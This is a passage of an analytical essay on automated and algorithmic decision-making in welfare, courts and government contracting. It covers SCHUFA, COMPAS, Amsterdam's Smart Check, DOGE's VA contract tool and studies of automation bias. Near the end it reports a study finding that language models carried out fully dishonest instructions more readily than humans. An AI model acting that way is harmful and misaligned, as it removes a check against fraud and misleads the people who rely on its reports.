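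In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole Green had pointed out in the word "solely". The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A woman whose loan application had failed asked SCHUFA to explain her score. SCHUFA replied in general terms and said that it only informed lenders, who made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could get an explanation from neither company, since the lender does not know how SCHUFA calculates the score and SCHUFA could say that it had decided nothing.

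The ruling treats some decision-support systems as decision-makers, depending on how people use them. It concerned a private company, but its reasoning could also apply to a benefit office that buys fraud scores and almost always acts on them. National courts have to decide how much a user must rely on a score for that reliance to count as "strongly".

In February 2025 the same court considered the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. It ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company had used her data to reach the result, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. The ruling partly answers Weizenbaum's complaint that people cannot challenge a machine if nobody can explain how it works, although a company may still ask a court or regulator to protect its trade secrets.

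Later changes have mostly made automation easier or postponed new duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to clarify when automated decisions are allowed, including for contracts that a person could have assessed instead. The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits as high-risk, and requires them to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law has postponed high-risk duties, with the first now due in December 2027.

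Britain has gone further with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. The Act replaced the general restriction with a general permission. An organisation may now make most significant decisions by computer alone if it tells people, lets them respond, and lets them obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. The Act also counts a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", so an organisation can no longer avoid the rules by having a clerk approve every result without reading it. As with the policies that Green collected, much depends on what counts as "meaningful".

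European law of this kind might have stopped Robodebt, because the government would have needed a statute authorising the decisions, and officials had already been told they lacked one. It would probably have done much less for the Dutch parents. The demands for repayment rested on a statute, people took part in many of the decisions, and a parent who insisted on human intervention would have reached an official, and later a judge, who believed the law required her to repay everything.

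## Risk scores and learned models, 2016–2026

Anyone who read Robodebt's code could have found the instruction to divide a year's income by 26. Many offices now use programs that rely on numerical weights instead of written instructions like this one. A developer gives a computer thousands of past cases with known outcomes, and the computer adjusts the weights until its predictions fit those outcomes as closely as possible. If the benefit office built its fraud score this way, the weight on an irregular income might come out at 0.37 without anyone having considered whether that was right.

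If no designer wrote the rule, it is hard to say whose judgement a claimant could challenge. But people still choose the outcome a learned model predicts, called the label, and the data it learns from. They also decide how bad each kind of error is, where to set the threshold, and what to do with people who score above it. Any of these choices can be a moral or political one, even if the person making it thinks of it as a technical detail.

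### Labels and data

American hospitals use risk scores to find patients who would benefit from extra help, such as a dedicated nurse. Ziad Obermeyer and three colleagues examined one widely used score in "Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations" (2019). The score was meant to identify the patients with the greatest need for care, but no database records need, so the developers had the program predict how much each patient would cost. Hospitals then treated a high predicted cost as a sign of high need.

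The program did not use race, and its cost predictions were about equally accurate for black and white patients. But black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic enrolment, they had about a quarter more chronic illnesses. American hospitals and insurers had spent less on black patients than on white patients with the same illnesses, partly because black patients found it harder to get care.

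Suppose two patients both have diabetes and heart failure. One lives near a clinic and has medical bills of $12,000 a year. The other can't get time off work to see a doctor and has bills of $7,000. A program that offers extra care to patients with bills above $10,000 would offer it only to the patient who already gets care. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* calls this "label bias", which occurs when developers train a model on a biased stand-in for what they want to predict.

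Obermeyer's team then trained their own models on the same patients, using different labels. About 14 per cent of the highest-risk group were black when the model predicted total cost, and about 27 per cent when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The count of conditions is also imperfect, because it includes only those a doctor has diagnosed. An insurer that wants to save money has good reason to predict cost, so whoever picks the label also decides what the program is for. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that the findings come from one algorithm at one medical centre and may not hold elsewhere.

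The Dutch tax authority's model for childcare benefit, which helped select the parents in the scandal described earlier, shows how the choice of data can introduce discrimination. The model learned from applications that officials had already found correct or incorrect, and officials then examined the highest-scoring new ones by hand. Someone had included a column recording whether the applicant was a Dutch national, which the Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled discriminatory in 2020. With that column, the model could reproduce any bias against foreigners in the earlier decisions without anyone writing a rule against them. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the officials who reviewed these files were not told why a file had scored highly, which weakened their review.

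Removing such a column may not prevent bias, because a postcode or surname can carry much of the same information. The American hospital score was biased even though it had no column for race.

### The COMPAS dispute

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending, was biased against black people. It had obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, which used them mainly to decide whom to release before trial, and checked who was arrested again within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts any score of 5 or more as "higher risk".

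| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rated higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those who did reoffend | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica and Northpointe (now equivant), the company that sold COMPAS, both did their arithmetic correctly but measured bias differently. The top two rows support ProPublica's charge. A black defendant who did not reoffend was almost twice as likely as a white one to have received a bad score. Northpointe relied on the bottom row, which shows that black and white defendants with bad scores were about equally likely to reoffend. On that basis, its *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the finding of bias.

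Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) explained how both could be right. In the Broward data, 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. When reoffending rates differ between groups, a score cannot be equally reliable for both groups and also have the same false positive and false negative rates for each.

An invented example with larger differences shows this more clearly. Two groups each contain 1,000 defendants. In group A, 500 will reoffend, and in group B, 200 will. The program detects 60 per cent of future reoffenders in each group. Its precision, the share of flagged people who reoffend, is also 60 per cent in each.

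| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged and will reoffend (60% detection) | 300 | 120 |
| Flagged in total (60% precision) | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged but will not reoffend | 200 | 80 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 80/800 = 10% |

An innocent member of group A is four times as likely to get a bad score as an innocent member of group B. Chouldechova gives the general relation, in which p is the base rate:

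**false-positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × detection rate**

The last two factors are the same for both groups and multiply to 0.4. The first factor is 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B, so the rates have to be 40 per cent for group A and 10 per cent for group B.

The county could equalise the false-positive rates, but it would have to give up something else. It could ignore three quarters of the flags in group A, chosen at random. The false-positive rate there would fall to 10 per cent, but the program would detect only 15 per cent of group A's reoffenders, and the victims of those it missed would suffer. Or it could make the predictions for group B worse until they wrongly flagged 320 people instead of 80, which would equalise the rates but help nobody.

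Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities rather than yes-or-no flags. They set out three conditions. The score should be calibrated in each group, so that 30 per cent of the people who score 0.3 reoffend. The average score of people who reoffend should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of people who do not.

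The proof is short. Let x be the average score of people who reoffend and y the average score of people who do not, and suppose each is the same in both groups. If the score is calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate p. Therefore:

- px + (1 − p)y = p
- y = p(1 − x + y)

For this to hold at two different values of p, the bracket must be zero, which makes y = 0 and x = 1. Everyone who will reoffend then scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. So the three conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that the three conditions can approximately hold together only if one of these exceptions approximately holds, and that the result applies equally to human decision-makers.

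### Choosing between definitions of fairness

The theorem shows that Broward County could not have satisfied every fairness criterion at once, but not which one it should have given up. Kleinberg and colleagues expressly decline to recommend a choice, and Chouldechova writes that fairness is a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one.

The argument for calibration is that without it, a score of 7 would indicate a different likelihood of reoffending for black and white defendants, giving judges a reason to consider race when reading the score. The argument for equal error rates is that innocent people in one group should not suffer more than those in another because the program is uncertain. The computer scientist Nathan Srebro told ProPublica that without equal error rates, one group ends up "paying the price for the uncertainty".

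However, a false-positive rate can change without anyone being treated differently. Suppose the police arrest another 500 people from group A for trivial offences, none of whom will reoffend, and the program flags none of them. Group A's false-positive rate falls from 40 to 20 per cent, yet the same 200 people still have bad scores they do not deserve. Equal error rates are an unreliable sign that a program treats individuals fairly, although a large gap is a good reason to investigate.

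In the COMPAS dispute, ProPublica also followed Northpointe in counting a new arrest as reoffending, but the police do not catch everyone who breaks the law. If they patrol black neighbourhoods more heavily, part of the difference between 51 and 39 per cent reflects where officers were rather than what defendants did. Some of the predictions that both analyses counted as errors would then have been correct.

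Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a reoffender does between 2.6 and more than 15 times as much harm as a false alarm. By the threshold formula given earlier, an office that accepted these figures should flag anyone whose probability of reoffending is above 28 per cent if the ratio is 2.6, or above 6 per cent if it is 15. The average Broward defendant of either race exceeds both thresholds. Anyone unwilling to treat the average defendant as high-risk must think these estimates understate the harm of a false alarm.

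Chouldechova showed that Broward County could reinterpret COMPAS scores so that they were wrong equally often for both races. Among defendants then rated higher risk, 69 per cent of black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants would have reoffended, so the county would in effect have required stronger evidence before giving a black defendant a bad score. County officials told ProPublica that they had changed nothing. They therefore kept the standard of fairness that Northpointe had chosen when it designed COMPAS to be equally accurate for each race. The judgement had moved to a supplier, and the company partly concealed that there had been a choice by calling its test racially neutral.

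### The case for scores

The same theorem applies to judges, who also make mistakes. Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and three colleagues measured those mistakes in "Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" (2018), a study of about 750,000 New York City bail cases from 2008 to 2013. New York judges were supposed to decide whom to release before trial by considering only the risk that the defendant would not return to court, so the team trained a model to predict that risk.

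Nobody knows whether a defendant whom a judge jailed would have returned to court, and the judge may have noticed something in the courtroom that the files do not record. The team could deal with this because the courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges were much more lenient than others. They took the defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose outcomes were known, and used the model to choose which of them to jail until as many were jailed as under a stricter judge. The model's choices prevented more missed court dates than the stricter judges' additional jailings had.

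In the team's simulations, the model could cut missed appearances by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing missed appearances. It could do so while reducing the share of black and Hispanic people in jail. The judges had released almost half of the riskiest 1 per cent of defendants, and more than half of those released failed to appear.

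The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in "Algorithms, Correcting Biases" (2019) that judges paid too much attention to the current charge, which he called "current offense bias". For example, a judge may jail a first-time defendant accused of a serious assault and release a shoplifter who has missed court five times. A well-designed program avoids this mistake. Sunstein added that a program can show the trade-offs between different aims. A legislature could use one to estimate how many more people would miss court if judges had to jail the same proportion of defendants of each race.

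The main objection is that both works take the aim as given. A judge who releases a risky defendant may have predicted the risk correctly but decided that keeping her with her children mattered more. The bail study calls this problem "omitted-payoff bias". The study tested some other aims, including preventing violent crime and reducing racial disparities, and still found large gains. It could not test aims on which the files held no data, such as sparing a defendant's family. It therefore gives strong evidence that judges predict badly, but weaker evidence that they choose badly between aims.

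The results also leave New York with a political question, because the city could use better predictions to reduce missed court dates or the number of people in jail. Sunstein could reasonably answer that politicians can debate this only once somebody has calculated the options. But the study was a simulation in which the model's recommendations took effect automatically, and real judges can ignore a score.

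### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam tried to make these choices openly. The city wanted a model called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation. Investigators could then demand bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, reject a larger share of those it investigated, and avoid bias.

Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model's code and documents and spent eight months analysing them. The model used 15 features, none of them explicitly gender or ethnicity, and a type of algorithm that people can inspect. An application went to an investigator if it scored above 0.56. The Dutch Algorithm Register's entry, *Researchworthiness*, lists a data-protection assessment, a human-rights assessment and an ethical guide.

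Developers trained the model on past investigations, so the label was a caseworker's earlier opinion that an application was worth investigating. The city admitted that this was subjective. The original model produced these results:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not warrant investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
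| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks biased against foreigners on the measures in the first three rows and against Dutch people on the measure in the last. Amsterdam chose to equalise the second measure across groups because it wanted to spread the burden of unjustified investigations evenly. It rejected the last measure because it thought this tested efficiency more than harm to vulnerable people.

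The city's preferred measure also has a weakness. Suppose an office wrongly flags 10 per cent of each of two groups. If 80 per cent of one group fill in their forms correctly, each of those people has a one in eight chance of an unjustified investigation. If only 40 per cent of the other group do, their chance is one in four. A city could reasonably prefer either measure, and Amsterdam put its reasons in writing, so others could dispute them.

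To correct the model, developers gave more weight in the training data to Western nationals who had deserved investigation and non-Western nationals who had not, and less weight to the other two groups. On recent applications that investigators had rechecked without consequences for the applicants, the gap between Western and non-Western nationals almost disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other people grew.

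From June to August 2023 the city used the corrected model on all new applications. It now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 per cent more often than men. Investigations increased but were barely more likely than before to find a problem. Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold was too low, because developers had labelled more than half of the training cases as worth investigating, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of claimants. Nobody has fully explained why the bias changed direction. The city shelved the project in November.

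When groups differ in their true rates, the theorem rules out equality on every measure at once, but better predictions can still narrow several gaps together. Lighthouse Reports goes further than the theorem in arguing that reducing one kind of bias in such cases always increases another. Amsterdam's model failed partly because it did not predict well.

The city had also sought outside advice, and some of it was hostile. Braun, Geiger and Guo (2025), in *L'expérience de l'aide sociale basée sur l'IA*, report that Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights campaigner who had informally advised the city for nearly two years, was shocked to hear that it planned to score every applicant. A council representing benefit claimants objected too. These critics doubted that the city should score claimants at all, but it put most of its effort into scoring them fairly. Research described in the Max Planck Society's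 *Automatically disadvantaged* suggests that such doubts are hard to remove. Benefit recipients largely rejected AI in welfare decisions, and offering them a right to appeal raised their trust only slightly.

Amsterdam's procedure was still valuable because the city had defined success in advance, so it could tell that Smart Check had failed and stop after three months. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its own model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. Shelving Smart Check did not make Amsterdam's system fair, however, because applications went back to caseworkers, who had wrongly investigated women more often than men.

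### Contracts for veterans' care

Officials can also state a policy in ordinary English and have a large language model apply it. In February 2025 President Trump ordered American agencies to review their contracts within 30 days. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), got the job of helping the Department of Veterans Affairs with its review. DOGE was a cost-cutting body that Elon Musk then ran. Lavingia told ProPublica that he finished the first version of a tool on his second day. The tool put the label "munchable" on contracts that the department could cancel.

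ProPublica's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts* prints the instructions DOGE gave the model for reviewing contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs. The model was to spare direct patient care and consultants whose work the department could not do itself. It was to mark for cancellation anything "multiple layers removed from veterans care", anything the department's own employees could easily do, and programmes on diversity or climate. The model received only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, roughly 2,500 words.

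These instructions are a policy on what a health service for veterans needs, and experts ProPublica consulted thought it was a poor one. The model marked internet contracts as "munchable" because they were several layers removed from clinical care, although a hospital cannot treat patients without internet access. Cary Coglianese, whose defence of automation appeared in the previous section, said that deciding what the department could do in-house required a sophisticated understanding of medical care and staffing, which the model did not have.

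Lavingia did not define "diversity, equity, and inclusion" or say what a reasonable price for maintenance would be, so the model's output depended on the associations its training had given those terms. No official decided what they should cover. The model also did not reliably follow its instructions, which exempted audits and compliance reviews, and it marked many such contracts for cancellation. A policy written in English for a language model therefore leaves more doubt about what the program will do than Robodebt's division by 26 did.

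The instructions also included corrections for past mistakes. ProPublica found that they all dealt with contracts the model had failed to mark, not contracts it had marked wrongly. Lavingia guessed that a colleague had complained that an earlier version was not aggressive enough. Correcting only one kind of error has much the same effect as lowering the threshold for marking a contract, but nobody has to state how many useful contracts they would sacrifice to catch one wasteful one.

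The tool marked more than 2,000 contracts. The department said it had cancelled nearly 600 altogether, and Democratic members of a Senate committee later counted 655, according to ProPublica. Reporters could confirm only about two dozen cancellations from the tool's list, including a contract to maintain a gene-sequencing machine used in cancer research, so it is uncertain how much damage the tool did. Lavingia and the department said people had reviewed every decision, but staff told ProPublica they could not see who made the final choices. An email sent before Lavingia arrived had limited staff to 255 characters to defend a contract, and one employee recalled having only a few hours to do it. Review under those conditions is a clear example of weakening that the language model did not cause.

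Lavingia published his code with Musk's approval, so outsiders could read the policy and criticise it line by line. They could not have done this with the private thoughts of an official who cancelled contracts by hand. Contractors still could not learn from the code who had decided to cancel their contracts.

The department has since had trouble supervising other uses of language models. FedScoop reported in 2026 that the department's inspector general had found clinicians using department-supplied AI chat tools without proper oversight, which created risks for patients and made errors hard to monitor.

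### Three philosophers on learned models

"The Threat of Algocracy" (2016), by the Irish legal philosopher John Danaher, gives the best-known argument that automated decision systems threaten democracy. Danaher used "algocracy" to mean government in which algorithms structure and constrain public decisions. He adapted an older objection to rule by experts. The state coerces people, so on many theories of legitimacy they must be able to understand its decisions and take part in them, however good the results. He argued that learned models find patterns people cannot follow. As the models become more accurate, the case for using them grows stronger, but people become less able to understand the decisions or take part in them. Danaher considered whether society could refuse to use the models, which would give up their benefits, or help people keep up with them, for example through tools that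 explain their output. He doubted that either would work well enough.

One can reply that claimants never understood much of what happened inside a welfare office, and that democratic control depends more on who sets the aims and who can check the results. The Amsterdam case supports this reply. The city's model was simple enough to inspect, and its critics understood the proposal but had too little power to stop the city from trying it. Danaher could answer that Amsterdam accepted a simple model, whereas an office under pressure to save money will take the most accurate one available. The seriousness of the threat he describes then depends on how much accuracy an office loses by using a model that people can read, which varies from task to task.

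Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, made a different objection in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He distinguished "reckoning", the calculation that computers excel at, from "judgment", which he described as deliberation grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action. A system with judgment would care whether its picture of the world was true, and would look again when the two didn't match. Smith thought that existing machines did not do this, though he did not rule out that future ones could. He worried that people would give machines tasks that require judgment, or would come to expect only reckoning from one another.

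A contract in the veterans' department shows what he had in mind. The model could extract no information about it and recorded every field as "not found". Someone who cared whether the answer was right would then have opened the document, but the model marked the contract as munchable on the ground that there was no evidence of direct clinical support. The contract was for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients safely.

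However, a tired clerk with 90,000 contracts and 30 days might have made the same mistake, and a programmer could have prevented it with an instruction to send incomplete records to a person. A model with no commitments also predicted better than the New York judges, who presumably cared about their decisions. Commitment matters most where nobody has said what to predict, or where the stated aim has stopped making sense. This is a stronger reason to have committed people choose an office's aims and review its results than to have them make every prediction.

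Louise Amoore, a political geographer, doubted that anyone could judge these systems from outside. In *Cloud Ethics* (2020) she criticised the usual demands to open the black box, write a code of ethics and put a responsible human in charge. A learned model's output depends on its training data, on many people's adjustments and on everyone whose behaviour supplied the data, so no single author can give a full account of it, just as people cannot give a full account of themselves. Amoore wanted critics to attend to the doubts and alternatives that disappear when a model reduces many possibilities to a single score. For instance, Amsterdam's model sent an applicant who scored 0.57 to an investigator, just as it would have sent one who scored 0.95, and the score left out everything that might have made someone hesitate.

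Her account describes well how a threshold can hide uncertainty. But if everyone involved with a system shares responsibility, an official can use that as an excuse, much as Admiral Moorer blamed the Pentagon's computers. A court can still hold an office liable for a program that nobody fully understands. Partial accounts were enough to establish that Amsterdam chose which kind of error to equalise, that Northpointe chose equal accuracy, and that someone at the Dutch tax authority included a column for nationality.

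## Experiments on people who receive machine advice, 1999–2026

Nearly all the offices described in the last section left the final decision to a person. Amsterdam's investigators could drop a case that Smart Check had flagged, and judges in Broward County could release a defendant with a high risk score. The law often requires that someone have this power. In the 1990s, psychologists began using simulated aircraft to test what people do with it.

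### Missing what the machine misses

In "Does automation bias decision-making?" (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students use a simple flight simulator, keeping the aircraft on course while watching a set of gauges. Half of the students also had a computer that monitored the gauges and prompted them to act. They knew that the computer was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right. A few times, the computer failed to alert them to a problem shown on a gauge, or recommended something that the gauges contradicted.

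Students with the computer responded to about 59 per cent of the problems it did not alert them to, while students without it responded to about 97 per cent of the same problems. When the computer gave bad advice, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time. Psychologists call missing such problems an omission error and following bad advice a commission error. Both are forms of automation bias.

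A caseworker in the benefit office would make an omission error if she never opened the file of a claimant with a low fraud score and so missed that the office was underpaying him. She would make a commission error if she stopped a payment because of a high score, even though the payslips in front of her explained the discrepancy.

The students were not responsible for real passengers, and they could see the right answer by glancing at a gauge. But professional pilots made the same kinds of error in related experiments, and Green reports that automation bias persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to verify the machine's recommendations.

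### Judges with risk scores

Judges follow machine advice less closely. In 2002 Virginia began giving judges across the state a risk score for people convicted of drug and property offences, to help them divert the lowest-risk quarter from prison or jail. "Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans" (2024), by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, found that offenders with high scores got longer sentences than before and those with low scores got shorter ones, but found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time. Virginia did not assign the scores at random, so other changes in its courts could have affected these comparisons.

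Part of the explanation is that judges were lenient with young offenders. Youth strongly predicts reoffending, so it raised the score, but courts have long treated it as a reason for leniency because young people seem less to blame. These judges may have understood the risk and decided that something else mattered more. Green counts Virginia among the places where judges departed from algorithmic advice in detrimental ways. That is fair if the only aim of a sentence is to prevent crime, but a judge who spares a 19-year-old is exercising moral judgement of the kind that critics of automation want to protect. Few people would want to protect the other pattern for which Green cites evidence, that judges in several places were harsher on black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

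Researchers ran an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, where court commissioners decide after an arrest whether to release someone on a "signature bond", which is a promise to return, or to demand cash bail. From 2017 to 2019 the county tried the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses people's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss court or commit a new crime. A formula combines the scores with local policy to recommend a signature bond or cash bail. Clerks calculated the scores in every case but gave them to the court only if the case number ended in an even digit (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*).

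Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 of these cases.

| Share of cases | Court did not see the advice | Court saw the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Court and PSA both chose a signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Court and PSA both chose cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Only the PSA chose cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Only the court chose cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |

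The court's decisions matched the PSA's advice in about 70 per cent of cases when the court did not see the advice, and in 75.5 per cent when it did. The tool therefore changed the decision in perhaps one case in eighteen, a much smaller influence than the second figure alone might suggest.

It is harder to tell whether the changes were improvements, because nobody knows what a person who had to post bail would have done without it. Random assignment avoids this problem. Let r be the share of people who would commit a new crime if released on a signature bond. Since people with even and odd case numbers are similar, r is about the same in both groups.

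- Wrongful releases are people released on a signature bond who did commit a crime, and the researchers can count them.
- Correct releases are those who did not, and the researchers can count them too.
- Unnecessary bail = (1 − r) − correct releases.
- Total errors = wrongful releases + (1 − r) − correct releases.

Subtracting one group's total from the other's cancels out the unknown (1 − r). In the preliminary data of Imai and colleagues, wrongful releases were 22.4 per cent of cases without the advice and 21.3 per cent with it, and correct releases were 52.4 and 53.1 per cent. Total errors were therefore about 1.7 percentage points lower with the advice, a difference well within what chance would produce. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant improvement.

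They also found that the PSA would have done worse alone, as would a large language model, mainly because the tool recommended bail for too many people who would have stayed out of trouble. In the simulations of New York bail decisions, by contrast, a learned model beat the judges, but the PSA is much cruder and adds up points for nine factors. The comparison also depends on the moral choice to count one unnecessary demand for bail as exactly as bad as one wrongful release. Imai and colleagues note that the tool's recommendations look too severe unless the county considers missed court dates and new crimes serious enough.

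*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results. Commissioners moved modestly towards the advice. Among people with the second-highest score for new crime, 45 per cent got a signature bond when the commissioner had the PSA and 58 per cent when he did not. But across all cases, the researchers found no significant change in missed court dates, days in jail, racial fairness or new crimes, which 28 per cent of people committed when the commissioner had the PSA and 27 per cent when he did not. The researchers suspect that the PSA predicted poorly in Dane County and that bail made little difference, since they estimate that it deters only about 5 per cent of the people arrested. If so, even perfect use of the advice could hardly have improved the outcomes.

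The Associated Press (2019) described a hearing that suggests how the advice worked in practice. A man with three pending misdemeanour cases, one for attacking his fiancée, had also missed a court date. Commissioner Brian Asmus called it "a close call" and said he would "go along with the Public Safety Assessment", and the man went free. Asmus had heard both lawyers and recognised that the case was difficult, so he had not stopped judging. But he used the tool to decide a case that the lawyers' arguments had not settled, and one might most want a person to decide such cases.

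The pattern is similar in other courts. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, concludes that decision aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment Instruments More Often?* attributes this to judges frequently ignoring the advice, which they are free to do.

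Whether judges are right to ignore an algorithm's advice seems to depend on the judge. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied bail decisions in a large American city in "Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion" (2023). When judges overrode the algorithm, 10 per cent of them did better than it would have done and 90 per cent did worse. Most judges did no better than if they had chosen at random which cases to override.

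### Officials and convenient advice

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc looked for automation bias among people making administrative decisions in the Netherlands. In "Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making" (2023), they asked participants to decide which teacher's contract a school should not renew. They showed participants a prediction of each teacher's performance, along with other evidence that contradicted it. They told some participants that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had.

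In the first experiment, 605 participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than to follow the expert. A second experiment, with 904 people, had the same result and also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants followed a negative prediction more readily when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's group, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence.

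This result is worrying for the benefit office. A caseworker who scrutinised high scores for people like herself but accepted them for everyone else would override the system often enough that her prejudice would look like careful oversight.

But the third experiment found no selective adherence among 1,345 civil servants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the childcare-benefit scandal, which had happened shortly before, had made officials wary of discrimination. This is plausible, but they had not tested the same officials before the scandal. The evidence for selective adherence therefore comes from ordinary citizens in an imaginary job, not from the officials whose behaviour matters most.

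Comparing the algorithm with a human expert also limits what the experiments can show about deference. If people trust any confident adviser too much, they will follow the algorithm and the expert equally often, and the study will report no automation bias.

### Identifying aircraft

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn applied the question to military decisions in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), which surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and had 10 or 7 seconds to judge from the shape of the wings and tail whether each aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then offered an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the opinion was right or wrong.

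People with the least background in AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. Those with a little more were the most prone to follow its wrong advice, and this tendency levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they know. But only 25 of the 9,000 answered the study's factual questions about AI correctly, so the people at the top of the scale were mostly familiar with AI rather than expert in it.

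Three years later, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point did the same task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared them with the 702 people in the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Predicted chance of switching to the AI's wrong answer | 18.2% | 8.3% |

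The second row covers the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the advice, and adjusts for practice scores, age, sex and background in AI. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had "undergone extensive testing" as when it was still in training, while the public hardly distinguished between the two.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the difference but say they cannot prove it. The practice scores suggest that skill may also explain it. With only two possible answers, a group that gets 52 per cent right is barely doing better than chance. Someone who knows he is guessing has good reason to take advice, and it seems harsh to call that a bias. The statistical adjustment accounts for this only as far as five practice rounds can measure a person's skill.

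The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice about 45 per cent of the time, which it calls algorithm aversion. This figure may be too high. Each cadet had five easy rounds, and four of the nine conditions used an AI adviser, so about 524 easy rounds should have included AI advice. The study counts 516, which suggests that it included rounds in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. If so, it may have counted cadets as averse to algorithms when they were right, received the same answer from the AI and kept to it.

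People might do worse outside the experiment. Participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, and Green cites research in which this step improved how people used algorithms. An officer who sees a recommendation first has no answer of his own to defend. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review which found that people make more of these errors when a machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Improving a system may therefore make its remaining mistakes harder for people to catch.

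### Setting a goal instead of telling a lie

In all these experiments the machine advises and the person decides. Nils Köbis and colleagues reversed the roles in "Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour" (2025), a set of 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. Many of the studies used a task in which people report the result of a die roll and are paid more for higher numbers, so they can earn more by lying.

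About 95 per cent of people were honest when they reported the die rolls themselves. Others told a machine how to report for them. When they had to write explicit rules, such as "if the roll is 3, report 6", about 75 per cent were honest. When they only had to set a dial between maximising accuracy and maximising profit, no more than 16 per cent were honest.

A participant who writes a rule has to spell out the lie, but one who turns the dial towards profit can leave the machine to work out that profit requires lying, and need never think about a particular false report. The participants who used the dial judged the aim rather than the case, and they reached a different answer. Their advance decisions were worse, contrary to the frequent assumption among defenders of relocation that deciding in advance means making the same decision with more time to think. A minister who orders software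 to "maximise recovered overpayments" similarly sets an aim and can avoid thinking about individual cases.

The stakes were small, and the cheating took money only from a research budget. Some participants may also have taken a dial marked with profit as permission to use it. Köbis and colleagues ran further studies in which people gave written instructions to language models or to other people. Participants did not always ask machines to cheat more than they asked humans to, but the machines were far more likely than the humans to carry out fully dishonest instructions. A clerk who balks at an order gives his superior a reason to reconsider it, and automation can remove that check even if nobody's morals change.

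### Green's burden of proof

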